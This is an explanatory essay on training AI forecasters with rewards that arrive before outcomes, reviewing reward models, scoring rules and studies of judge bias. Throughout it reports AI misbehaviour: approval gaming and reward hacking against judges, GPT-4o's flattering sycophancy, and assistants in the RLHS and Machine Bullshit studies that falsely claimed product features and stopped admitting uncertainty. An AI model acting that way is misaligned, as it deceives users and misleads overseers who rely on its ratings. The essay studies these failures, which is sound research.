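# Training AI on forecasts and other tasks whose outcomes arrive late

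## What delayed outcomes do to a training loop

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its answers with a number called a reward, then adjusting the system so that well-rewarded answers become more likely. The method has brought large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, large gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer within seconds. Forecasts, investment recommendations and predictions about public policy can't be checked this way because the events that would settle them are weeks or years away, too late to provide rewards during a training run. Developers can ask a judge how good a forecast looks, but these rewards may teach a model to win approval instead of being right.

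### Where a reward comes from

A language model turns a piece of text, the prompt, into a response using billions of internal numbers called weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how reinforcement learning changes them. The company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, and rates each one. It updates the weights to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely, then repeats the process.

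A person can supply the rating, but people are slow and a training run needs a great many ratings. Developers therefore usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict judges' ratings, and use its predictions as rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. In the standard design, which Lambert traces to the Bradley-Terry model of preference, judges compare two answers at a time. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training fits the scores so that the probability of a judge preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If one answer scores one point higher than the other, judges should prefer it about 73% of the time.

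A program can grade answers to some tasks by comparing them with the ground truth. Lambert gives the example of a model adding up the prime numbers below 20. A few lines of code extract the final number and give a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. If the task is to write a computer program, the grader runs the code on known inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. But an explanation of opportunity cost has no single correct wording, so someone or something has to judge how clear and helpful it is.

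The two kinds of reward behave differently under hard optimisation. A reward model's score is a proxy for the quality of an answer, and Lambert explains that optimising hard against it tends to improve the real quality for a while and then lower it, even as the score keeps rising. For example, models learn to write long, confident-sounding responses that score well but help no more than shorter ones. This is approval gaming, which means raising a judge's rating of an answer without making the answer better. A model can do this without intending to, because training reinforces whatever earned the rating.

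OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward for GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company blamed a combination of changes, but thought the clicks had probably made matters worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. Small-scale user tests before the launch had looked good. In an earlier notice about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

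### Forecasts and their scores

A forecast question can be used for training only if someone has specified how its answer will be determined. Its resolution is the point at which it gets its official answer, and also the procedure for determining that answer. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a daily question about whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will fall between 84 and 85°F, which is resolved using a published weather record. The horizon is the time between the forecast and the resolution. The information cutoff is the last date from which the forecaster may use evidence. Developers have to enforce this cutoff when the questions are about past events, but not in live forecasting, where later evidence doesn't exist yet.

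Most forecasting systems answer with a probability, usually measured by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.7 therefore scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, so a training run uses the negative of the score as its reward. Answering 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so stating one's true probability gives the best expected score.

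Neither 0.09 nor 0.49 shows whether 0.7 was a good forecast, because calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, exists only across many forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that when a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives events a probability of 0.7, about 30% of them don't happen. But training on one of those 30% still pushes the model away from its forecast of 0.7.

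### One run and three questions

Suppose a training run lasts from 1 January to 31 March 2027. On the first day, the model answers three questions, which resolve in ten days, nine months and six years. Three months is a realistic length. Lambert mentions a reinforcement learning run of nearly four weeks for one openly documented model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that the length of whole training runs for the largest language models has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. It also expects runs of more than about nine months to make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Developers will therefore not simply extend runs until the outcomes arrive.

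| Question asked on 1 January 2027 | Wait for the outcome | Use a judge's opinion as a stand-in | Use past events instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank raise its interest rate on 11 January? | The reward arrives with eleven weeks of the run left | Possible, with little time saved | Decades of earlier rate decisions |
| Who will win the national election on 1 October? | The reward arrives six months after the run ends | A reward the same day | Earlier elections, only a few per country |
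| Will a new tax credit have raised business investment by January 2033? | The reward arrives several generations of models later | A reward the same day | Only policies adopted by early 2021, whose results the model may already have read about |

Han and colleagues' FutureWorld system gives a model up to 500 questions at eight in the evening, all due to resolve the next day. The model searches the web and states a probability for each question, and the system stores the whole attempt. At half past eight the following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, fills in the rewards and updates the weights. Over eight days, three small open models generally became more accurate and better calibrated. Even with a delay of only one day, however, an average of 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable answer when the system checked, because a source had not yet published or the event had been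 rescheduled. Han and colleagues discarded those questions, which probably biases the training data towards events that are reported promptly. They name longer delays as an open problem.

With a delay of nine months rather than one day, a developer could keep the election forecast on file and apply the reward in October, but the weights that produced the forecast would have changed many times since January. The reward would then measure the performance of a version of the model that nobody uses any more. The tax question would take longer to resolve than the model would stay in use.

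The second option has been tried recently, with fair success. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) object to outcome rewards because they take weeks or months to arrive and cannot distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess. They had another language model, which was not shown the outcome, grade each stage of a forecaster's work using a rubric that covered the search, the evidence, the inference, the basis for the probability and the notes carried forward. Each stage received a score between 0 and 1, or −1 for a grave fault such as an invented fact. On 229 resolved questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, the better of two models trained this way improved its Brier score from 0.192 before the reinforcement stage to 0.151 after it. On 126 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, its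 score improved from 0.162 to 0.147, while the human reference score was 0.134.

So training on plausibility judgments, which are ratings given before the outcome is known, can make a model more accurate. But all the test questions had resolved by mid-September 2026, so horizons of years remain untested. Chai and colleagues also report a result that is awkward for process grading. They checked 150 forecasting attempts on 30 live questions by hand, and attempts with a detectable reasoning error were correct about as often as attempts without one. They take this as evidence that outcomes fail to expose bad reasoning. It could equally mean that the errors a reader can detect had little to do with whether the forecast was right, and 30 questions are too few to tell which.

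The third option is to replace the question with an older one of the same kind that has already resolved. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses events that have since resolved to generate rewards automatically, without human annotators. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. They let it search the web during training, limited the results to material published before each question's cutoff, and used the Brier score as the reward. This removes the wait, but the model never practises on the 2027 election itself, so what it learns from old questions has to carry over to new ones.

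### An election, a share and a tax

In *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call forecasting challenging for reinforcement learning because the outcomes are very noisy as well as late. Tasks differ in how noisy and how late their outcomes are, and in whether an outcome appears at all.

An election is the cleanest of the three tasks because it has a fixed date and an official result, but one result is very weak evidence about the forecasters. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) records four estimates of Hillary Clinton's chance of victory from the morning of the vote: 72% from FiveThirtyEight, 91% from The New York Times, 98% from The Huffington Post and 99% from the Princeton Election Consortium. Clinton lost, so their Brier scores were 0.52, 0.83, 0.96 and 0.98. If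 a small shift in a few states had made her the winner, the scores would have been 0.08, 0.01, 0.0004 and 0.0001, and the ranking would have reversed. Rewarding a model on that election would have trained it to be cautious, but the same forecasts would have trained it to be bold if Clinton had won.

A stock recommendation produces evidence every trading day, but "buy" doesn't specify when to judge the result. The share may rise 4% in a month and lose 10% over the year, so the developer has to choose which figure counts and whether to subtract the movement of the whole market. Much of any single price change comes from news that no analyst could have foreseen. Making a profit is also different from forecasting well, a distinction Xu and colleagues draw from the M6 forecasting competition, so a reward based on returns does not directly measure the quality of the forecast behind a trade.

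Rewarding an early measurement because it is available can make the final outcome worse. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) reports an example from a simulated business where agents had to keep goods in stock. Training on a daily score for restocking single items raised the daily scores but lowered profit over 90 days. The daily score ignored how each morning's order affected later ones through delivery fees, ageing goods and a shared pot of cash. The setting is a shop rather than a stock exchange, but the example shows that this problem can occur even when the early score is a real measurement rather than an opinion.

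The outcome of a tax policy forecast may be impossible to observe. Take the forecast that a tax credit will raise business investment by 2% over six years. In 2033 the statistics office will publish a figure for investment, and probably revise it later. But nobody will observe what investment would have been without the credit, so economists will have to estimate the credit's effect, and they may disagree. If the legislature rejects the credit, there will be no effect to estimate. Xu and colleagues' survey covers only predictions that someone can later verify against outcomes, and it excludes the estimation of historical effects. A forecast of a tax's effects can't be resolved without such an estimate.

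### What a judge can reward today

A reward paid on the day of the forecast can depend only on the question, the answer and the evidence available that day. Delay alone would do no harm if the judge knew enough. Let q be the probability that the available evidence really supports, and p the probability that the model states. The expected Brier score is then

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term is luck, which no forecaster controls. A judge who knew q could compute the first term without waiting for the outcome and reward the model for keeping it small. Chai and colleagues prove a related result for training: if the rubric's grades are calibrated to the eventual reward, training on them moves the model in the same direction on average as training on the outcome would, with less noise.

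The condition is hard to meet because a judge has only a belief about q. Suppose the evidence supports 0.7 and the judge believes 0.9. A judge who rewards closeness to that belief gives full marks to a forecast of 0.9, whose expected Brier score is 0.25, and marks down a forecast of 0.7, whose expected score is 0.21 (lower is better). Training then reproduces the judge's error. Most judges also read the argument accompanying the forecast, so a model can also earn a good rating through length, fluency and apparent thoroughness. Checks made before the outcome is known can reject malformed answers and inconsistent reasoning, as Xu and colleagues point out, but they cannot verify the prediction.

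*Recursive forecasting*, Arun's proposal on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a fictional model in 2032 that gives excellent forecasts up to a month ahead. During training, developers checked its short forecasts against real outcomes but had a reward model judge the longer ones immediately. Asked in August about a November election, the model produces a more polished argument than usual, but events soon diverge from its forecast. In the story, the model could have forecast the election well, but training had never rewarded it for doing so. This is a thought experiment and doesn't show how often real models behave this way.

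The problem is therefore to find a reward that arrives in time and is still highest for the accurate forecast, even when another forecast would look better to the judge. Researchers have proposed several remedies. Developers can train a model on events that have already resolved, provided that it does not already know the outcomes. Proper scoring rules remove the gain from misstating a probability once the outcome is known, and long track records average out luck. A chain of shorter forecasts divides a distant question into steps that each resolve soon. Prediction market prices replace one judge's belief with that of many people who have money at stake. When no outcome is expected soon, developers can still score forecasts against one another, for instance by checking that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one.

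## What judges can tell about a forecast before it resolves

A judge who rates a forecast before its outcome is known has little to go on except the forecaster's argument, so the rating is useful only to the extent that better arguments accompany more accurate forecasts. Forecasting tournaments make it possible to measure this relationship because they collect written explanations along with the probabilities and later record what happened. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used data from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, which a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They found that explanations contain information about accuracy, but that human raters pick up only part of it.

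### Sixty patterns of reasoning

ACE forecasters gave probabilities on questions about politics, economics and security, and could add an explanation. Many put little effort into this, and the stock phrase "Affirming prior forecast" appears more than 37,000 times in the data. Karvetski and colleagues kept each forecaster's first explanation for each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. That left 55,463 forecasts with explanations, half of them no longer than 35 words.

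The researchers defined sixty patterns of reasoning and predicted how each would relate to accuracy. For example, they expected statistical reasoning (working out from past cases how often such events happen) in better forecasts and simplification bias (reducing a complicated situation to a simple story) in worse ones. OpenAI's model GPT-4o scored each forecast and its explanation on every pattern, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), which cost about $400 in total. A regression then combined the scores into a single number, using the weights that best predicted accuracy in other forecasts.

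Some questions are much easier than others, so the researchers measured accuracy against the crowd. They took the median of the 11 forecasts that other people had made just before and compared Brier scores:

accuracy = (c − o)² − (p − o)²

A forecast's score is (c − o)² − (p − o)², where c is the crowd's median, p is the forecaster's probability, and o is the outcome (1 or 0). In December 2013, one forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before the new year, arguing that time was short and that Kim had shown no willingness to talk. The talks did not resume. If the crowd's median was 5%, this forecast scored 0.0025 − 0.0004 = 0.0021, slightly better than the crowd. Only 43% of the forecasts beat the crowd.

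The combined score had a correlation of .19 with the accuracy of single forecasts. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) Its correlation with a forecaster's average accuracy over a season was .51, based on 1,770 cases in which someone explained forecasts on at least ten questions that season. Older text-analysis methods, which mostly count kinds of words, had correlations of .06 for single forecasts and .39 for forecasters' season averages.

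Much of the difference between .19 and .51 comes from luck, which no explanation could predict and which largely averages out over many questions. The .19 therefore understates how well explanations reflect a forecast's quality. In a separate comparison across seasons, the pattern scores predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the forecaster's record the previous season did (.16 against .13).

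### Human raters and long explanations

In the last season of ACE, forecasters on a parallel platform rated the usefulness of other people's explanations from 1 to 5, following a checklist from the tournament's training course. Karvetski and colleagues compared these ratings with the pattern scores for 5,190 explanations with at least three ratings each. To keep the comparison fair, they took the pattern weights from the three earlier seasons.

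They then repeated the comparison on a second dataset, Team Dynamics, from an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute. It has 42,809 rated explanations on 24 questions that resolved in the summer of 2025. This also checked for leakage. GPT-4o's training data could have included the outcomes of the ACE questions, but it ended in October 2023, long before the new questions resolved.

| Correlation with accuracy | Single forecasts | Whole forecasters |
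|---|---|---|
| ACE, human ratings | .07 | .40 |
| ACE, pattern scores | .23 | .50 |
| Team Dynamics, human ratings | .19 | .33 |
| Team Dynamics, pattern scores | .16 | .46 |

On ACE, human ratings accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in the accuracy of single forecasts, and the pattern scores for about 5%. The gap for whole forecasters is based on only 141 people and could be due to chance. On Team Dynamics, human ratings did slightly better than the pattern scores for single forecasts, so human judges are not always as weak as they were on ACE. The difference may be due to what the raters were asked. The Team Dynamics raters said how much an explanation helped them update their own forecast, while the ACE raters marked it against a checklist.

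The ACE comparison also favoured the model in two ways. First, GPT-4o saw both the probability and the explanation, while the human raters saw only the explanation. The raters therefore could not check whether the two agreed, which was one of the most informative patterns. Second, the weights on the patterns came from thousands of resolved forecasts. The pattern scores are thus plausibility judgments corrected by past outcomes, and a developer who simply asks a model "how good is this forecast?" will probably not reach .23.

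The human raters predicted accuracy only weakly, but it is more worrying that they rewarded length. Their ratings correlated at .62 with the square root of an explanation's word count, although length was almost unrelated to the accuracy of single forecasts (−.03 in this sample). On Team Dynamics, length was the strongest single correlate of the ratings, at .53. The ACE raters also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was the clearest warning sign of a bad forecast after the regression controlled for the other patterns.

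These preferences matter for training because a reward model would learn them easily. Karvetski and colleagues could predict the human ratings from the patterns in an explanation and its length with a correlation of .74, far better than anyone could predict accuracy. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes asking experts to compare pairs of explanations, training a reward model on their preferences, and adding its scores to rewards based on outcomes. If those experts resembled the ACE raters, the reward model would give higher scores to longer explanations.

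### Bad forecasts are easier to spot than excellent ones

Karvetski and colleagues sorted the 55,463 forecasts into nine equal groups by pattern score. Average accuracy relative to the crowd rose from −0.13 in the lowest group to −0.04 in the third, but by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. In groups based on human ratings on ACE, accuracy rose from −0.10 to −0.05 across the lowest three, with no detectable change within the middle or top three.

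Part of the explanation is that when the crowd is nearly right, a forecast can be much worse than the crowd's but only slightly better. If the crowd's forecast is 5% and the event does not happen, the best possible forecast beats it by only 0.0025 in squared error, while a forecast of 90% loses to it by about 0.81.

The rest probably depends on what a reader can learn from the text. A reader can see that a forecaster relied on a hunch, ignored contrary evidence or wrote an argument that does not fit the stated probability. But two careful explanations may look equally good even though one forecaster chose a misleading set of past cases and the other found the report that mattered. To tell them apart, a judge would need to know the subject better than the forecasters do. The pattern scores stayed informative further up the scale when applied to forecasters rather than single explanations,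 since habits show more clearly across ten or more explanations than in one.

### What a rating is worth when choosing

Suppose a developer collects 100 forecasts and keeps the one with the highest rating. If ratings and accuracy follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, a forecast rated z standard deviations above average has an expected accuracy r × z standard deviations above average. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain in accuracy is about 2.5r standard deviations.

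The gain is 0.18 standard deviations at the human raters' correlation of .07, and 0.58 at a correlation of .23. Enlarging the pool adds little when the correlation is low. The highest-rated of 10,000 forecasts has a rating about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, but at a correlation of .07 the gain is only 0.27 standard deviations.

The real gains would probably be smaller still, because the calculation assumes that accuracy keeps rising, when it levels off among the best-looking forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues tried a related kind of selection, keeping the ten or twenty forecasts with the best pattern scores from the first thirty on each question. This did little to improve the combined forecast, especially when they used the median, which already limits the influence of bad forecasts. Choosing forecasters by their average pattern score over the season worked better.

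There is still a good case for judging early. A rating is available the same day, and it needs only one explanation, so it works for a forecaster with no track record. Pattern scores cost less than a cent per forecast. They are most informative about the worst forecasts, and throwing those out is useful even if the judge cannot rank the rest. Some evidence suggests that the link extends to AI forecasters. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a language model rated forecasters' reasoning on five dimensions, and its ratings were close to human raters' on a sample of 170 predictions. Models that fell well short of GPT-5 on two of the dimensions also made worse predictions.

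### Why training is different from choosing

Choosing among 100 finished forecasts doesn't change them, but training changes how the model produces later ones. The ACE correlations describe people who had little reason to imitate the signs of good reasoning, so those who mentioned base rates had usually thought about them. A model rewarded for mentioning base rates can learn to do so in every answer, whether or not they affect its probability, which would weaken the correlation that justified the reward.

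*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is a judge's consistent preference for things other than quality, such as length or flattery. When someone picks a single winner, noise causes much of the error, because the winner is often just the forecast that the judge happened to overrate. Over thousands of training examples, the noise averages out, so the model can learn the judge's consistent preferences. It will then tend to raise its scores by improving its forecasts or by appealing to the judge's bias, whichever is easier.

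On ACE, an explanation one standard deviation longer than average (on the square-root scale) was rated about 0.62 standard deviations above average. If the raters were responding to length itself, a model could earn that reward by writing more, with no expected improvement in its probability. Writing more is also much easier than making the probability more accurate.

More elaborate reasoning does not guarantee a better forecast. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents could forecast past events using only evidence from before a simulated date. Agents that could search this evidence chose the right answer 68.8% of the time. When they also had to build a graph of the causes leading to the event, they were right 64.4% of the time, although the graphs captured more of the events that turned out to matter.

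Outside forecasting, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against ordinary AI judges earned steadily higher scores from those judges, while their scores from a separate gold-standard judge began to fall. Models trained against judges that reasoned before scoring also did well with the gold-standard judge, but that judge too was rating answers rather than checking them against events. Splitting the judgment into a checklist doesn't remove the problem. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained directly on checklist scores learn to overproduce the surface behaviours that score well.

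### Arguments that change the verdict

An explanation can also change a judge's mind about an answer without changing the answer itself. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested this on 100 common-sense questions, using the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against every answer without adding new evidence. The researchers collected 3,000 ratings from people of the answers with these arguments, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and compared them with earlier ratings of the answers alone.

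A supporting argument raised people's average rating of wrong answers by about 0.5 points. An opposing argument lowered their rating of correct answers by more than a point. Supporting arguments also lowered people's ratings of correct answers, by 0.26 points on one set of questions and 0.44 on the other, perhaps because arguing for something obvious makes it seem doubtful. Supporting arguments swayed the 17 language models in the same study more than they swayed people, raising the models' ratings of wrong answers by 0.8 to 1.0 points.

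*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of 14 AI models that judged answers to questions about images. The judges could check each answer against the image, and the researchers varied only the accompanying explanation. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when they came with no explanation, 29.7% when they came with a plain justification, and 28.6% when they came with a step-by-step rationale. Deliberately persuasive arguments misled the judges no more than ordinary plausible ones.

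The judges also rejected fewer correct answers when they saw an explanation (12.6%) than when they saw a plain justification (23.3%). They became more willing to accept answers in general, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed most of the effect. In training, a shift like this would reward a model for attaching a convincing explanation to any answer, correct or not.

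Neither experiment involved forecasts, but forecasts are probably harder to judge. Cai and colleagues' judges were misled even with the image in front of them, and a judge of an unresolved forecast cannot see the event. The arguments may also come from skilled persuaders. In *Import AI 414*, Clark describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, was better than people at leading others to both correct and false answers.

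### Training a forecaster on judged reasoning

Chai and colleagues' experiment, in which a model rewarded only for graded reasoning became more accurate, tests this concern directly. They also trained other versions, with less consistent results. They used two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, each with and without a system of notes. With the system, the model regularly summarised its evidence and current probability before continuing, and the judge graded each stage separately. Without it, the judge gave one grade to the whole attempt.

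| Training run | ForecastBench Brier score, before and after | Polymarket Brier score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| With notes, PPO | 0.192 → 0.151 | 0.162 → 0.147 |
| With notes, GRPO | 0.192 → 0.176 | 0.162 → 0.160 |
| Without notes, PPO | 0.198 → 0.197 | 0.221 → 0.238 |
| Without notes, GRPO | 0.198 → 0.179 | 0.221 → 0.162 |

Seven of the eight scores improved, two of them by 0.002 or less, and one got worse. This is good evidence that judged reasoning can teach a model something about forecasting. The best model's confident forecasts also became more reliable. All 26 of its Polymarket forecasts with at least 90% confidence were correct, while the original model was right 77% of the time when it was more than 80% confident.

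The design of the judge probably helped. Chai and colleagues told it not to reward length, self-praise or the number of searches, and to look for specific faults, such as counting several copies of one report as independent evidence. Invented facts automatically scored −1, a rule that relies on the judge to catch bad work, which the ACE results suggest is what judges do best. Even so, the reasoning grew longer during training, by 16% with PPO and 26% with GRPO. The GRPO model wrote more and forecast less well, so the extra length did not simply reflect better thinking.

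Some of the improvement may come from copying other forecasters. The rubric allows forecasts to be based on market prices, and the models could search the live web. Chai and colleagues describe one attempt in which the model first gave a 4% chance that a character in a television episode would say "leprechaun". It then read about the episode, found a high price for "yes" on Polymarket, and raised its forecast to 94%. The answer was yes. Looking up the price is a sensible way to forecast, but it would not help with a question that has no market.

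The experiment also lacks a run that trained the same model on outcomes, so it cannot show whether judged reasoning is a better or worse reward than the real result. Chai and colleagues do derive when an imperfect rubric should be the better reward. Errors in the grades push training in the wrong direction, but the grades also remove the luck in the outcomes. The rubric gives the more accurate training signal for a stage of reasoning if its error is smaller than the reduction in noise, measured in standard deviations. The proof assumes a fixed model, but training changes the model, so grades that are nearly right for its current attempts could be badly wrong after thousands of updates. This run had only 136 updates, from 680 questions in batches of five.

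## Feedback collected before and after the consequences of advice

A persuasive answer can earn a high rating by making the judge expect a better result than the advice will bring. One remedy is to ask for the rating later, when the judge knows how the advice turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the wait with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows the judge a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. This experiment comes closest to a direct test of whether early approval trains a model to please, although the advice was about televisions and restaurants rather than elections or taxes.

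### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues divide each case into two phases: the user talks to the AI, then acts. The user's utility is the total benefit from the second phase, with later benefits counting for less:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴺr_N

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the benefits at each step after the conversation, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and N is the number of steps.

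Someone who rates the AI straight after the conversation has to guess this total. Let s be a possible state of the world, such as "this television has 8K resolution", and let U(s) be the utility the user can expect in that state, given what the user goes on to do. Then

foresight value = the sum over all s of b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = the sum over all s of w(s) × U(s)

The only difference is in the probabilities. The probability b(s) comes from the user's own belief after the conversation, so the AI can influence it, while w(s) comes from a source that the conversation cannot affect. Liang and colleagues use a world model as this source, here a language model that simulates what happens next without reading the conversation.

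Suppose that buying a television is worth +1 if it has the resolution the customer needs and −1 if it does not, and that buying nothing is worth 0. The chance that it has the resolution is 30%, but the assistant praises it until the customer is 95% sure. The foresight value of buying is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and the hindsight value is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. More praise can push the foresight value towards 1 but does not change the hindsight value. An assistant rewarded on hindsight value can affect its reward only through what the customer does next, so it does better by talking the customer out of the purchase.

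### A shop with hidden features

Each shopping scenario offered three products of the same kind, each with a price and eight features. The assistant could see the full table of features, though some entries were unspecified. The customer could not see the features and had one absolute requirement. Scenarios about restaurants and online courses followed the same pattern.

Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, simulated the customer. It talked to the assistants of two shops, decided what to buy from each, and chose the shop with the more satisfactory service. With immediate feedback, it chose the shop without information about how the purchases had turned out. With partial hindsight, it first received limited information about the outcome, such as whether the product met the requirement. With oracle hindsight, it received the full information before choosing.

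The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each of two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and trained both models as assistants using two algorithms. In PPO, the assistant writes new answers and a reward model scores them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answers in the stored comparisons more likely, without using a reward model.

To measure whether customers were actually better off, Liang and colleagues defined a true utility:

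- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest product with the feature divided by the price the customer paid

A customer who pays $1,860 for a suitable television when another suitable one costs $1,438 gets 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77.

Under immediate feedback, satisfaction climbed steadily during training while true utility fell below zero. Under hindsight feedback, both rose. The first version of *RLHS* (2025) gives these final results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

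| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (PPO) | True utility (PPO) | Satisfaction (DPO) | True utility (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

An average utility of −0.71 is possible only if at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed. Customers would have done better on average by buying nothing, yet they gave almost perfect ratings. In one conversation, an assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, which its table did not specify, and the customer bought the television. The assistant trained with partial hindsight recommended the $1,438 model, which did have 8K.

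PPO lowered utility more than DPO did. This may be because the assistant generates new answers during PPO training and learns to repeat the ones that the reward model overrates, while DPO trains it on a fixed set of answers.

Feedback given with partial hindsight still missed some omissions. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant described the $950 one as the only option that qualified. The customer bought it and it met the requirement, so the outcome didn't expose the omission. Customers can penalise such an omission only if they learn about the other product, which they seldom do. The same is true of an investor who follows a recommendation and never looks up the shares the adviser failed to mention.

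### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then replaced the simulated customer with 200 human participants, using 10 shopping scenarios from their test set. In each scenario, ten people used a Llama-3-8B assistant trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, asked about features or prices, and read replies that the assistant had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. After buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product.

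| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row matters most for training. With about 100 people per assistant, the 0.05 difference in early ratings could easily be due to chance, so those ratings could not be used to distinguish a harmful assistant from a useful one. The later ratings differed by more than a point.

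Among people who used the hindsight-trained assistant, those who gave higher early ratings tended to get higher utility. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation among users of the other assistant. This is consistent with the worry that ratings no longer reflect quality once a model has trained on them, but the study compared two trained assistants and did not follow one through training.

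The participants spent no money of their own, and half of them finished in under five minutes. They learned the outcome moments after deciding, so the study measured the effect of knowing an outcome but not of living with it for a year. The assistants had also learned from a simulated customer. Liang and colleagues compared this customer with people in ten scenarios, using 30 people for each. Its preferred shop matched the majority's every time, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but nothing in the check suggests that the main result depends on quirks of the simulated customer.

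### When the assistant does not know

In most of the shopping scenarios, the assistant could look up the right answer in its table. Forecasting is harder because nobody has the answer yet. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, examines a similar case. Its title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. For the cheapest product in each scenario, the researchers varied whether the feature the customer wanted was present, absent or unspecified in the assistant's table. They then counted how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature.

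| What the table showed | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after immediate-feedback training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |

In the unspecified cases, the share of replies amounting to "I don't know" fell from 62.3% before training to 9.7% afterwards. To test whether training had damaged the model's information about the facts, the researchers also asked the question in multiple-choice form and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. These probabilities changed much less than the model's claims to customers, so training had mostly preserved the information but made the replies stop reflecting it.

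The last row is the worrying one for forecasting. "The data do not settle this" is often the accurate reply to a question about an election nine months away, and immediate feedback nearly eliminated such replies in this test. Unlike the shop assistant, a forecaster can take a middle course by answering with a probability, but nobody has run this test on stated probabilities.

The training used only shopping conversations, but it also affected performance outside shopping. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, a test of whether models can recognise invented facts, Llama-3-8B scored 0.57 before this training, 0.50 after training on immediate feedback and 0.58 after training on hindsight feedback.

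### A simulator that may be wrong

In the first version of *RLHS*, the system gave the customer ground truth about the product after a purchase. No ground truth exists yet for business investment in 2033, so a simulator can only supply a prediction, which nobody can check until then.

Liang and colleagues argue that the method doesn't need an accurate simulator. The simulator may make errors, but they don't depend on what the assistant tells the user, so the assistant gains nothing by trying to distort the predicted outcome. They tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model, which simulated outcomes less accurately. With PPO, true utility ended at 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback.

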